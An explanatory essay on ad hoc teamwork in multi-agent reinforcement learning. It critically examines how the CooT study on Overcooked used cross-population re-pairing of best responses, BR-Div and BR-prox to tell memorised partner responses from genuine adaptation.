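# Memorisation versus generalisation in ad hoc teamwork: testing coordination by re-pairing agents across training populations

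## Best responses, conventions and partners an agent has not met

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with partners it has not trained with and cannot make arrangements with beforehand. Research on it often uses a video-game kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns the team 20 points. A cook that has practised at length with one partner may score very well with that partner, and the score can be the same whether it has learned how to work with other cooks or only how to respond to that one.

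Carroll and colleagues found signs of the narrower kind of learning. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies and much worse with a stand-in for a human player, a model that imitated recorded human games. Part of the drop occurred because the stand-in was a weaker player. But an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher with it, so the other agents could have scored more than they did.

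### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Peter Stone and colleagues set out the formal challenge in 2010, asking for an agent that can collaborate "efficiently and robustly" with teammates it does not know, on tasks to which all of them can contribute. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem, all of which fit a pick-up football match among strangers. First, the agents have had no chance to assign roles, agree on signals or train together. Second, the agent under test, which the survey calls the learner and other papers call the "ego agent", cannot control how its teammates work, though its actions may influence what they do. Third, all the agents want the common task to succeed, though some teammates may have further aims of their own.

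Zero-shot coordination is closely related to ad hoc teamwork. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine independent designers whose agents will have to work together, such as car makers whose self-driving cars will share a road. The designers may agree on a training method, but they train their agents separately, and the agents first meet when the test begins. Mirsky and colleagues class this as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, but Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the two problems can have different right answers.

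In ad hoc teamwork the learner has to take its partners as they are, whereas zero-shot coordination lets everyone prepare for strangers. A game from Hu and colleagues shows the difference. Two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing. Suppose a newcomer joins a group of players who have each settled at random on one of the nine 1-point levers. The newcomer should also pull one of those nine, for an average of about 0.11 points, because nobody in the group pulls the 0.9 lever. But two designers who both know that their agents will meet as strangers should have both agents pull the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one that stands out. Other-Play, Hu and colleagues' training method, finds this solution.

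### Best responses and conventions

Write J(a, p) for the team return of learner a with partner p, meaning the total score the two can expect from one episode. A best response to p is a policy that earns as much with p as any policy could:

BR(p) ∈ arg maxₐ J(a, p)

This definition holds the partner fixed, so the best response to a cook who drops half the onions may still have a low return. Researchers usually cannot compute a best response exactly in games as large as Overcooked, so they train a policy against the frozen partner and use the result instead. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, supplies reference returns estimated in this way for most of its test partners.

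An agent's best response may differ between partners because many tasks have more than one good solution. Two agents who meet head on in a passage can both keep left or both keep right. Each is a convention, a way to coordinate that works only if both agents follow it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines conventions by their returns, so that policies score well together if their conventions are compatible and badly if they are not. Some conventions may also earn higher returns than others, and a team can be stuck with a poor one because one member follows no other.

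In the passage, keeping left and keeping right earn the same return, so chance decides which one the agents learn. If one agent happens to move left more often early in training, moving left starts to earn the other a slightly higher return, and the other agent's shift to the left then strengthens the first agent's habit. Another run, with different random starting weights, can settle on the right instead. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that learn to swerve to avoid a collision. Each robot works perfectly with the partner it trained with, but robots from separate runs would crash half the time. In the lever game, agents that Hu and colleagues trained together earned the full point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

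### Self-play, cross-play and the cross-play matrix

Self-play pairs policies that were trained together, and cross-play pairs policies that were trained separately. A cross-play matrix is a table with one set of policies as rows, another as columns, and the average return of each pairing in the cells.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-round signalling game small enough that such a table can be filled in by hand. In each round, one player, Alice, sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of the signals A, B, C or D. Her partner, Bob, sees the signal and guesses the number. A correct guess scores 1 point and a wrong guess scores −1. Either player can opt out of a round for 0 points. After every round, Bob learns the true number.

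Any one-to-one code from numbers to signals works perfectly if both players use it, and there are 24 such codes. Say that the first pair has settled on 1→A, 2→B, 3→C, 4→D. The second pair uses 1→A, 2→C, 3→B, 4→D, and a third uses 1→B, 2→A, 3→D, 4→C. If each Bob sticks to his own pair's code and never opts out, the expected scores over the 16 rounds are these:

| | Bob 1 | Bob 2 | Bob 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
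| **Alice 1** | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| **Alice 2** | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| **Alice 3** | −16 | −16 | 16 |

Each Bob is trained as a best response to the Alice in his own pair. These matched pairs lie on the diagonal and all score 16. The six swapped pairs in the other cells average about −10.7. The first two codes agree on the numbers 1 and 4, so swapping their Bobs leaves half the guesses right and gives a score of zero. The third code shares nothing with either, so any swap involving it makes every guess wrong.

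Trained agents can show gaps this wide. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a redesigned kitchen in which the cooks see only part of what is going on, self-play agents on one layout averaged 154 with their training partners and −55 with agents from other runs. The second figure had a wide spread of 124, as expected if only some runs happen to arrive at compatible habits.

A high score off the diagonal is also informative, because it means one response works with two partners. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which learner and teammate must reach the same landmark, A or B. Several teammates may take very different routes to A, but going to A is a best response to all of them. Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial. A learner trained only with these teammates will always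 go to A, and will do badly with a teammate that heads for B.

### One learner, many partners

The usual remedy is to train with more than one partner. Researchers first use one procedure to produce a set of partner policies, called a population. They then freeze those policies and train a single learner to earn the highest average return across them, so that the learner is a best response to the population as a whole. Sriraman and colleagues note that this learner may do worse with a given partner than a specialist would, because it has to use part of the episode to identify its partner.

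Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used this method in a cooking game based on Overcooked. They built their population from 32 self-play agents with different random seeds, keeping versions of each from the beginning, middle and end of training so that the learner met partners with different habits and levels of skill. Including the earlier versions improved the learner's results with new partners. With self-play partners it had not met in training, its team delivered an average of 11.2 dishes per episode, compared with 6.9 for a learner trained only with the finished agents. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

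A population can still miss whole ways of playing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where onion soup takes fewer moves. Self-play agents all learn to make onion soup, and a learner trained with them spoils the plan of a human who would rather cook with tomatoes. The human's choice lowers the score, but it is an ordinary preference. Adding more agents that make onion soup to the population would not prepare the learner for it.

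A varied population also does not guarantee that the learner adapts. In the signalling game, Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob against pools of Alices of increasing size. As the pools grew, Bob had more trouble adapting and drifted towards one fixed policy, a compromise among the Alices' codes. Learning such a policy is easier than learning to identify each partner's code first.

### Memorisation and generalisation

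Learners with good scores can still differ in what they have learned from their training partners. Suppose two Bobs have both trained with Alice 1 and Alice 2 from the table. The first has stored both codes. The codes differ only on B and C, so he opts out the first time he sees either signal, learns from the revealed number which Alice he has, and follows her code from then on. He averages about 15 points out of 16. The second Bob has stored no codes. He opts out whenever a signal is new to him, remembers the revealed number, and guesses it when the signal appears again. He loses a round to each new signal and averages about 12.

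The Bob with the stored codes scores higher than the other Bob with their training partners. With Alice 3, he gets nearly every round wrong and finishes near −15, whichever of his two codes he uses. The other Bob still scores about 12, as he would with any of the 24 codes.

Memorisation is success that depends on the test partner resembling a training partner, because the learner replays the response it learned for that partner. Generalisation is success with partners for whom no response stored from training works well. Both definitions concern the source of success, not how a network represents its partners internally. A high score with the training partners is consistent with either, since stored responses work for those partners, and in this example the score even favours the Bob who memorised.

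Research on single agents had the same problem with levels instead of partners. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) cites results from CoinRun, a game with many distinct levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did markedly better on those levels than on new ones, and some of the gap remained at 16,000. The standard solution is to test on new levels. The equivalent in teamwork is to test with held-out partners, which researchers exclude from the learner's training and use only for evaluation.

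That step is necessary, but a learner can still rely on memorisation if the held-out partner's habits call for a response it already has. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained teams in which observers spot moving targets for drones to chase. They then replaced a team member with a policy trained by a different learning algorithm. The average score hardly changed, from 125 to 129, and they concluded that the agents had learned the game rather than their particular teammates. However, scores varied so much between episodes, with standard deviations above 140, that a sizeable loss could have gone unnoticed. Even a precise result would not have been enough to support their conclusion, because they did not check whether the new teammate called for different responses from the old one. If it did not, the agents could have kept behaving as before.

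The missing comparison is with a learner that picks one stored response and replays it throughout. Let the training partners be p₁ to pₙ, with best responses b₁ to bₙ, and let q be the held-out partner. This learner can expect at most the largest of J(b₁, q), …, J(bₙ, q). For Alice 3 that maximum is −16, so a Bob who earns 12 with her must be doing something else. For a new Alice who happens to use the first code, the maximum is 16, so a good score with her doesn't show whether Bob can learn a code.

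Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) ran the re-pairing test on Overcooked in *CooT*. The test uses a training population and an evaluation population, each containing partners and the best responses trained for them. It directly measures the returns when each best response plays with partners from the other population. If those returns collapse, replaying a stored response cannot explain a learner's success with the evaluation partners.

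## The Overcooked test: best responses swapped between training and evaluation partners

Wang and colleagues studied the Coordination Transformer (CooT), a neural network that takes in a record of recent episodes with a partner and chooses actions to suit that partner, without further training. Their main aim, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, was to compare CooT's scores with those of other learners. They ran the re-pairing test to check that the evaluation partners needed different responses than the training partners did.

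### Partners with hidden rewards

Wang and colleagues needed many cooks with different habits, so they rewarded each one for different things. They used Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), a method from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. HSP assigns points to events in the kitchen, and only the partner receives them. On most layouts, taking an onion from the dispenser can be worth −20, 0 or 10 points, and so can taking a dish. The partner can also lose 20 points for delivering a soup, and gain or lose a tenth of a point for standing still. A cook that loses 20 points for every dish it takes will learn to leave the dishes to its teammate.

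Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, the testing toolkit behind the experiment, write the partner's reward as

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w · φ(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary game reward, φ(s, a) records which events happen when the cooks take joint action a in state s, and w holds the points for each event. They keep r to discourage partners from sabotaging the cooking. At most three events can have points, which rules out the strangest combinations of habits. They also discard any partner that cannot complete a single delivery with its best response.

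Only the partner receives the hidden reward. Its teammate receives the ordinary game reward, and both learn at the same time with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. By the end of training, the teammate should be an approximate best response to the partner.

In this procedure the partner also adapts to its teammate, which a frozen partner would not do, so the pair can settle on conventions unrelated to the hidden reward. Re-pairing therefore separates a partner from a cook that suits its preferences and also breaks up two cooks that have practised together, and either change could lower the score.

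### From 36 pairs to a training set

Wang and colleagues give two descriptions of the 36 pairs they selected for training. According to the main text, all 36 partners come from the HSP population, but the appendix lists 21 HSP partners, chosen for the variety of events in their games, and 15 from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP). MEP rewards agents for varied actions and does not give them hidden preferences. If the appendix is correct, the researchers made about 40% of the training partners by a different method from the evaluation partners, which may explain some of the gap between the two populations.

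Each training example has three parts:

- a context, which consists of five recorded episodes of one partner playing with its best response;
- a query state, which is a single moment from the recorded games;
- a label, which is the action that this partner's best response takes in the query state.

Wang and colleagues built 125 contexts for each of the 36 pairs and 70 query states for each context, for a total of 315,000 examples. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to give the labelled action a high probability. The loss for a context C, query state s and labelled action â is −log M(â | s, C), where M(â | s, C) is the probability the network assigns to â given s and C.

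The design builds on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which predicts the best action in an unfamiliar task from examples of that task. Wang and colleagues treat each partner as a task, so the same state can have different labels for different partners. For instance, the best response may be to fetch a dish if the partner avoids dishes, or an onion if the partner avoids onions. The network can predict both correctly only if it uses the context to tell the partners apart.

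Wang and colleagues say they drew query states independently of the context, so that the network could not succeed by continuing a recorded episode. But the pseudocode in their appendix draws the query state from the context. If their program does the same, the network could sometimes find the right action by looking up an identical state in the context, and so would learn less about partners.

At test time the context starts empty, and each episode CooT plays is added to it before the next begins. Once the context holds five episodes, each new one replaces the oldest. The network's weights never change. In training, every full context shows a partner playing with its best response, so it contains examples of good play with that partner, but at test time it contains only CooT's own attempts, and the early ones may be poor.

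### Choosing the evaluation partners

The evaluation partners are also cooks with hidden rewards. Wang and colleagues removed the training pairs from the pool, then chose 10 partners from the rest for most layouts and 15 for a layout with several recipes. A random choice could have picked many cooks that need the same response, so they chose partners using Best Response Diversity (BR-Div), a measure from *ZSC-Eval*.

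The measure starts by counting events. For each candidate partner i, a vector θᵢ holds the average number of times each event occurs per episode when its best response plays with it. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product of their vectors, Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ. The BR-Div of a set of partners S is the determinant of the table of similarities within that set:

BR-Div(S) = det(K_S)

Suppose, for example, that one best response fetches six onions and one dish per episode, and a second fetches one onion and six dishes. Their vectors are (6, 1) and (1, 6). Each has a dot product of 37 with itself and 12 with the other, so the determinant is 37 × 37 − 12 × 12 = 1,225. If the second fetched six onions and two dishes, the determinant would be 37 × 40 − 38 × 38 = 36. If both had identical counts, it would be zero.

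Wang and colleagues sampled many sets using a method that favours large determinants, and kept the set with the largest determinant. Doubling every count in the example multiplies the determinant by 16, so the measure favours best responses that do more as well as those that vary more.

Measuring partners' best responses avoids rewarding what Rahman and colleagues called superficial differences between them. On one Overcooked layout, Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose sets of partners from 176 candidates, either by BR-Div, which measures the diversity of best responses, or by the partners' own behaviour. The BR-Div sets had more varied best responses, and the partners in them used the counters more.

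However, BR-Div compares the evaluation partners only with each other. Ten evaluation partners could need ten very different responses, and the training set could already contain all ten. The re-pairing test checks for this overlap.

### Scoring with BR-prox

The same toolkit supplies the score, Best Response Proximity or BR-prox. For a learner a and a partner p, it is

BR-prox(a, p) = J(a, p) / J(BR(p), p)

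A score of 1 means the learner earned as much with the partner as the partner's own best response did. In practice, the denominator is the return of a trained policy, so the score is too high if that policy falls short of the true best response.

The division puts easy and difficult partners on the same scale. On Coordination Ring, the layout Wang and colleagues used for the re-pairing test, the best responses to the ten evaluation partners earn between 0 and 140 points per episode. A learner that earns 20 points with a partner whose best response earns 40 has a BR-prox of 0.5, as does one that earns 70 where the best response earns 140. An average of raw returns would give the more capable partner much more influence. One of the ten best responses earns nothing, so Wang and colleagues leave that partner out of the BR-prox calculation to avoid dividing by zero.

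There is some evidence that scores from these partners reflect performance with people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five learning methods by their BR-prox and compared the ranking with one from games with human players, using valid data from 145 participants. The rank correlation was 0.90 on Coordination Ring and 1.00 on another layout, Counter Circuit. When they used ordinary self-play agents as the evaluation partners, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.10. These figures are rough because, with only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also note that researchers must write the list of events by hand and that it may leave out some of real partners' habits.

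### Re-pairing the two populations

Coordination Ring is a small kitchen with a circular path. The ingredients, dishes and serving area are in the bottom left and the pots are in the top right, so both cooks keep moving round the same loop and can easily block each other.

Wang and colleagues averaged returns over 10 episodes for each pairing. Only the matched pairs on the diagonal earned high returns. When they re-paired cooks across the two populations, returns were low.

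They concluded that memorised best responses to training partners do not generalise to the evaluation partners. This is evidence against replaying a single stored response, but it does not rule out every use of stored responses.

The size of the drop is hard to state because Wang and colleagues show the returns as a heat map and give no average for the matched or swapped pairs. They separately list the returns for the evaluation partners' own best responses, which give an idea of how high returns can go. Eight of the ten best responses earn 80 points or more, which is at least four soups in an episode of 200 steps. One earns 40 and one earns nothing. The partner with the zero return cannot contribute to a drop, because its matched return is already as low as a swapped one could be.

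Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough estimate of how well stored responses can score. PLASTIC, an older method by Samuel Barrett, keeps a library of known partners and a best response to each. As it plays, it updates the probability that each known partner is the current one, and uses these probabilities to choose which best response to play. On Coordination Ring with the evaluation partners, PLASTIC averaged 19.4 points per episode, or about one soup, while CooT averaged 38.3.

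PLASTIC can choose the wrong response, so the most suitable stored response for each partner might earn more than 19.4. Still, that score is only about a fifth of what the partners' own best responses earn, which agrees with the heat map. It is also above zero, so a cook with an unsuitable stored response can still get some soup served.

A blend of stored responses does better than PLASTIC. Wang and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train a network to imitate the best responses, given only the current state and no information about the partner. The network averaged 26.2 points, so a policy that treats every partner alike can earn about two-thirds of CooT's return.

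### The divergence check

Wang and colleagues added a second check, which compares the partners' actions. They sampled 10,000 random states from Coordination Ring and recorded what the training partners and the evaluation partners would do in each. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which increases as two probability distributions overlap less. The average was 0.3314 between training and evaluation partners, and 0.2976 between a random policy and the evaluation partners. They concluded that the training partners resemble the evaluation partners less than a random policy does.

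That sounds like strong evidence that the two populations have little in common, but a random policy is a poor yardstick. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never choose the same action.

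If the random policy chooses evenly among the six actions in Overcooked, its divergence from a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, is 0.655 bits in every state. The average of the two policies puts a probability of 7/12 on the deterministic policy's action and 1/12 on each of the other five, which gives it an entropy of 1.947 bits. The divergence is that entropy minus the mean entropy of the two policies, which is 1.292 bits because the deterministic policy has no entropy.

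The divergence between two deterministic policies is 0 bits in states where they agree and 1 bit where they differ. If they agree in 30% of states, their average divergence is 0.70 bits, so each is closer to the random policy, at 0.655 bits, than to the other. The same is true of any two deterministic policies that agree in less than about 34.5% of states. Yet 30% is almost twice the agreement expected by chance, which is about 17% for two unrelated policies that use the six actions equally often.

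The random policy is close to every other policy by this measure because it gives every action some probability. Two policies that each always choose the same action in a given situation have no overlap wherever their choices differ.

The partners' policies are probably less rigid than this, and an example with more randomness comes close to the reported numbers. If each partner chooses its favourite action with probability 0.8 and each of the other five with probability 0.04, its policy is 0.313 bits from the random one. Two such policies are 0.608 bits apart in states where their favourites differ, so if they share a favourite in 45% of states, their average divergence is 0.334 bits. Wang and colleagues do not say whether their values are in bits, but if they are, they match what one would expect from partners that favour the same action nearly three times as often as chance.

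A better baseline would be the divergence between partners within the same population. If two training partners also typically differed by 0.33, the evaluation partners would be no more unusual than another draw from the training population.

Even a sound comparison of this kind would provide little evidence about memorisation, because it measures what the partners do rather than the responses they need. The divergence therefore adds little to the re-pairing test.

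### How the learners scored

Wang and colleagues compared CooT with behaviour cloning and with two population-trained learners, one from HSP and one from MEP. Both learners have a memory that carries information forward during play. The table gives each method's average BR-prox with the evaluation partners.

| Layout | Behaviour cloning | MEP | HSP | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring** | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
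| **Coordination Ring, multi-recipe** | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| **Bothway Coordination** | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| **All five layouts** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

CooT has the best overall score, but it has no lead on Coordination Ring, the only layout with a re-pairing test. HSP, MEP and CooT all score about half as much as the best responses there, and the differences between them are smaller than the variation between training runs. If replaying one stored response cannot explain CooT's score, it is unlikely to explain HSP's similar score either, so the test gives no reason to prefer CooT's way of adapting.

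CooT's clearest lead is on the multi-recipe version of the ring. This layout adds tomatoes, accepts five kinds of soup and deducts 10 points for any other mixture. Partners can differ in which soups they prefer as well as in how they move, so a learner has more to find out. CooT scores 0.50, compared with 0.33 for HSP and 0.34 for the next best method, a version of HSP with an added summary of recent episodes. Wang and colleagues report no re-pairing test for this layout. The weak result for behaviour cloning suggests that a single blended response fails with these partners, but nobody has measured how well the separate stored responses would do.

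On Bothway Coordination, by contrast, behaviour cloning reaches 0.94 with no information about the partner, so one fixed policy is probably nearly as good as ten specialised ones. The cooks work in separate areas and cannot get in each other's way. CooT's 0.96 with unfamiliar partners is high, but it provides almost no evidence about whether CooT adapts to them.

HSP and MEP were also trained differently from CooT, with extra rewards for intermediate steps such as putting an onion in a pot. Without these rewards, HSP's average return on Coordination Ring fell from 41.1 to 10.2 and MEP's from 40.3 to 4.6. CooT needs no such rewards, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage, but it copies the actions of policies that have already learned to cook, so it never has to discover the sequence of steps for itself.

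In a smaller test on a football simulator, CooT played as one of three attackers alongside each of 10 unfamiliar pairs of teammates. It averaged 2.50 goals per episode, compared with 1.97 for behaviour cloning and 1.46 for HSP.

### Does CooT adapt to its partner?

A more direct sign of adaptation is a score that rises as CooT plays more episodes with the same partner. On Coordination Ring, it averaged 29.6 points in the first episode, when its context was empty, and 39.6 over the first five, so episodes two to five averaged about 42. Most of the gain came almost at once, and the average over the first ten episodes was only slightly higher, at 41.1.

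The order of events in the context also matters. When Wang and colleagues shuffled all the steps within the training contexts, CooT's average fell to 29.4, about what it earns with no context. Shuffling blocks of 20 steps did no harm. This suggests that the network uses short sequences of play, not just how often each event occurs.

In another experiment, they replaced CooT's partner without warning, using three partners with different hidden rewards: one that loses points for staying on the same tile, one that earns points for it, and one that avoids dishes. CooT took one to six episodes, 3.7 on average, to reach its usual return with the new partner. The old partner's episodes are only fully cleared from the context after five new ones, so in the slowest cases CooT may have recovered only once they were gone. In the fastest cases it recovered within one or two episodes, while most of the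 context still came from the old partner.

These results show that CooT's play depends on its partner, but not that it works out new responses. A learner that identified the most similar training partner and switched to the matching response would also improve after an episode or two. PLASTIC works this way and scores half as much, which counts against that explanation, though PLASTIC may be worse at identifying partners.

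### Fewer training partners and different test partners

If CooT relies on its training partners to cover the habits it will meet, it should do worse with fewer of them. Wang and colleagues cut the number of training partners from 36 to 24 and then to 12, again on Coordination Ring. CooT's average return fell by 24%, from 38.3 to 33.7 and then 29.1. Behaviour cloning's fell by 41.5%, from 26.2 to 15.3. CooT with 12 partners still did better than behaviour cloning with 36.

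The smaller loss is encouraging, but it does not show whether CooT memorises or generalises, because with 12 partners it has both fewer responses to store and fewer examples of how partners differ. Removing partners may also have reduced the total amount of data. When Wang and colleagues kept all 36 partners but reduced the recorded episodes for each from 250 to 150, CooT lost 28.6%, more than when they removed two-thirds of the partners.

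They also checked whether the results depended on the ten evaluation partners that BR-Div had selected. They drew two more sets at random and measured average returns on Coordination Ring:

| | BR-Div set | Random set 2 | Random set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour cloning** | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| **MEP** | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| **HSP** | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
| **CooT** | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |

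Behaviour cloning comes last with every set, but the order of the other three methods changes each time, so Wang and colleagues' description of the relative performance as stable is true only of behaviour cloning. The choice of partners evidently determines which of the other three comes first. CooT's highest average, 47.3, also has a standard deviation of almost 13 between training runs.

Changing partners is a mild test if the new ones come from the same source. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that HSP builds its training partners in much the same way as *ZSC-Eval* builds its evaluation partners. Partners in both populations have hidden rewards for similar lists of events, even if their best responses are not interchangeable.

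Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested a harsher change of partners. They trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the design CooT builds on, with 80 reinforcement-learning partners and tested it with partners that follow hand-written rules. They used OvercookedV2, where the cooks see only part of the kitchen. The transformer averaged 7.4 points, the same as an agent acting at random, and its returns stayed flat as it gathered more episodes. Longer contexts did not reliably help, and neither did adding the partner's actions to the input.

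The main experiments do not include CooT, which might have done better. The averages also depend heavily on the partners. The most capable rule-based cooks can deliver soup alone, so on several layouts even a random teammate scores about 40 points. With the least capable cooks, most agents score zero or less. Still, the flat returns show that training a transformer to predict good actions from past episodes is not enough to make it adapt to any new partner.

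Human players differ even more from the training population. Wang and colleagues had 36 people play eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents on Coordination Ring. The participants did not know which agent was which. Teams with CooT averaged 63.5 points per round, compared with 53.0 for MEP, 51.0 for behaviour cloning and 40.5 for HSP. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. HSP had the highest average with the artificial partners on the same layout but the lowest with people, so a small difference in BR-prox is a poor predictor of which agent will suit human players.

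The ratings for adaptivity were closer than the returns, at 3.1 for CooT and 2.9 for MEP. Nine participants wrote that CooT adapted to them, compared with five for HSP, four for MEP and three for behaviour cloning. Others complained that CooT blocked their way or ignored their plans. People also adjust to their teammates over eight rounds, so part of CooT's higher return may come from players learning to work with it. The re-pairing test cannot settle this, because it requires a best response trained for each partner, and Wang and colleagues had none for the human players.

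## What low scores between populations show about memorisation

Low returns between two populations are evidence about partners and their best responses. Drawing a conclusion about CooT or any other learner takes a longer argument:

1. A learner that memorises replays a response stored for one of its training partners.
2. No stored response does well with the evaluation partners.
3. So a learner that memorises does badly with the evaluation partners.
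4. So a learner that does well with them is not merely memorising.

Low scores in the re-pairing test support only the claim that no stored response does well with the evaluation partners. The learner is not part of the test, so judging whether it generalises also requires its own score with those partners.

For example, in a ten-round game, two players each press one of four buttons per round and score a point whenever they press the same one. After each round, they see what the other pressed. The two training partners always press 1 and 2 respectively, and the two evaluation partners always press 3 and 4. The best response to each partner is to always press that partner's button, which scores 10 with that partner and 0 with any of the others.

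Suppose a researcher tests two learners. One has stored "always press 1" and "always press 2", and picks one of them for the whole game. The other copies whatever its partner pressed last. The re-pairing test gives the same zeros in both cases, so those zeros don't show whether a learner has memorised its responses. With the evaluation partners, the learner with the stored responses scores 0, while the copier can miss only the first round and scores at least 9.

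### Reading the cross-play matrix in four blocks

A full matrix pairs both sets of best responses with both sets of partners. For the button game it looks like this:

| | Training partners (1 and 2) | Evaluation partners (3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training best responses** | 10 if matched, 0 if swapped | 0 |
| **Evaluation best responses** | 0 | 10 if matched, 0 if swapped |

Only the top-right block, where training best responses play with evaluation partners, shows whether stored responses work with the new partners.

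The top-left block tests the stored responses, since a response that fails with its own partner will probably fail with everyone. Its swapped pairs also show whether the training partners needed different responses. If they did not, the learner did not need to tell them apart. The bottom-right block gives the same information about the evaluation partners. The bottom-left block would matter only for a learner trained with the evaluation population.

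The two blocks between populations can differ widely, because a partner may have more than one best response. With the partner who always presses 1, "always press 1" and "press 1 first, then copy" both score 10. Suppose training happened to produce copying responses for the training partners and rigid ones for the evaluation partners. The training best responses would score 9 with the evaluation partners, and the evaluation best responses would score 0 with the training partners. The average between populations would be 4.5, less than half the matched score, which looks like a collapse even though a learner that replayed a stored response would score 9.

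Wang and colleagues report that only matched pairs earned high returns. If that is true of every cell, the scores in the top-right block are low and the problem does not arise. An average over both blocks would not have been enough to show this.

The example also shows that the result depends on which best responses the learner has stored. CooT learned by imitating the best responses in the matrix, so these are a fair stand-in for what it could have memorised. The evidence is less direct for HSP and MEP, which learned by playing with training partners and may have picked up more flexible responses than the specialists did.

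### The best stored response as the yardstick

A learner with many stored responses might choose well among them. As in the signalling game, the score to beat with an evaluation partner p is the highest that any of them earns:

M(p) = max J(b, p), over all stored responses b

This limit applies to any learner that keeps to one response for the whole episode, however it chooses that response. The average over stored responses is far too easy to beat. With 36 training responses and ten evaluation partners, as in the Overcooked experiment, the top-right block has 360 cells. If each evaluation partner had exactly one training response that suited it perfectly and the other 35 earned nothing, only ten cells (2.8%) would be high, and the average would be a thirty-sixth of the matched return. A heat map would show low scores almost everywhere, but a learner that picked the right response each time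 would earn the full matched return.

A real learner has to find the right response. The version of PLASTIC in *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) follows the policy for whichever known team seems most likely, so it can score below M(p) by misjudging the partner. PLASTIC's low return on Coordination Ring therefore does not show how well the best stored response would do.

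The comparison should also be made partner by partner. Suppose one evaluation partner in the button game always presses 1 and the other always presses 3. A learner that always chooses the best stored response scores 10 with the first and 0 with the second, for an average of 5. A learner that scores 5 with each has the same average, but no stored response could have scored 5 with the second partner.

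The highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, because some responses will have had lucky episodes. Suppose all 36 responses are equally good with a partner, and their returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the value of one soup. If each average covers ten episodes, the highest of the 36 will be about 13 points above the true value on average. This error favours the memorising explanation, so a learner that beats the inflated figure has passed a harder test than necessary. Researchers can avoid the error by choosing the best response on one set of episodes and measuring its return on another.

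### Other evaluation partners

The argument worked neatly with partners who always press 3 or 4. The table shows what happens with some others.

| | Always 3 | Always 1 | Never presses | Alternates 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best stored response** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Copying the last press** | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| **Switching between stored responses every round** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
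| **Partner's own best response** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A new partner who always presses 1 cannot expose memorisation, because the learner already has the perfect response.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) defines a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible teammate. If the stored responses form a coverage set, M(p) equals the best possible return with every partner, so no choice of partner would help to tell memorisation from generalisation. Four responses are enough if every partner in the button game sticks to one button. But if partners may follow any fixed sequence of ten presses, complete coverage would take a separate response for each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, because a policy can be sure of matching only one of them without a miss.

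Complete coverage is therefore unlikely in a game as large as Overcooked, but what the learner has stored can still cover a particular set of evaluation partners. Researchers can check this before testing the learner by comparing M(p) with the return of the best response to each partner. When the two are close, testing with that partner can't distinguish memorisation from generalisation. Excluding such partners makes the test better at distinguishing them, but the results then apply only to partners who require behaviour the learner hasn't stored.

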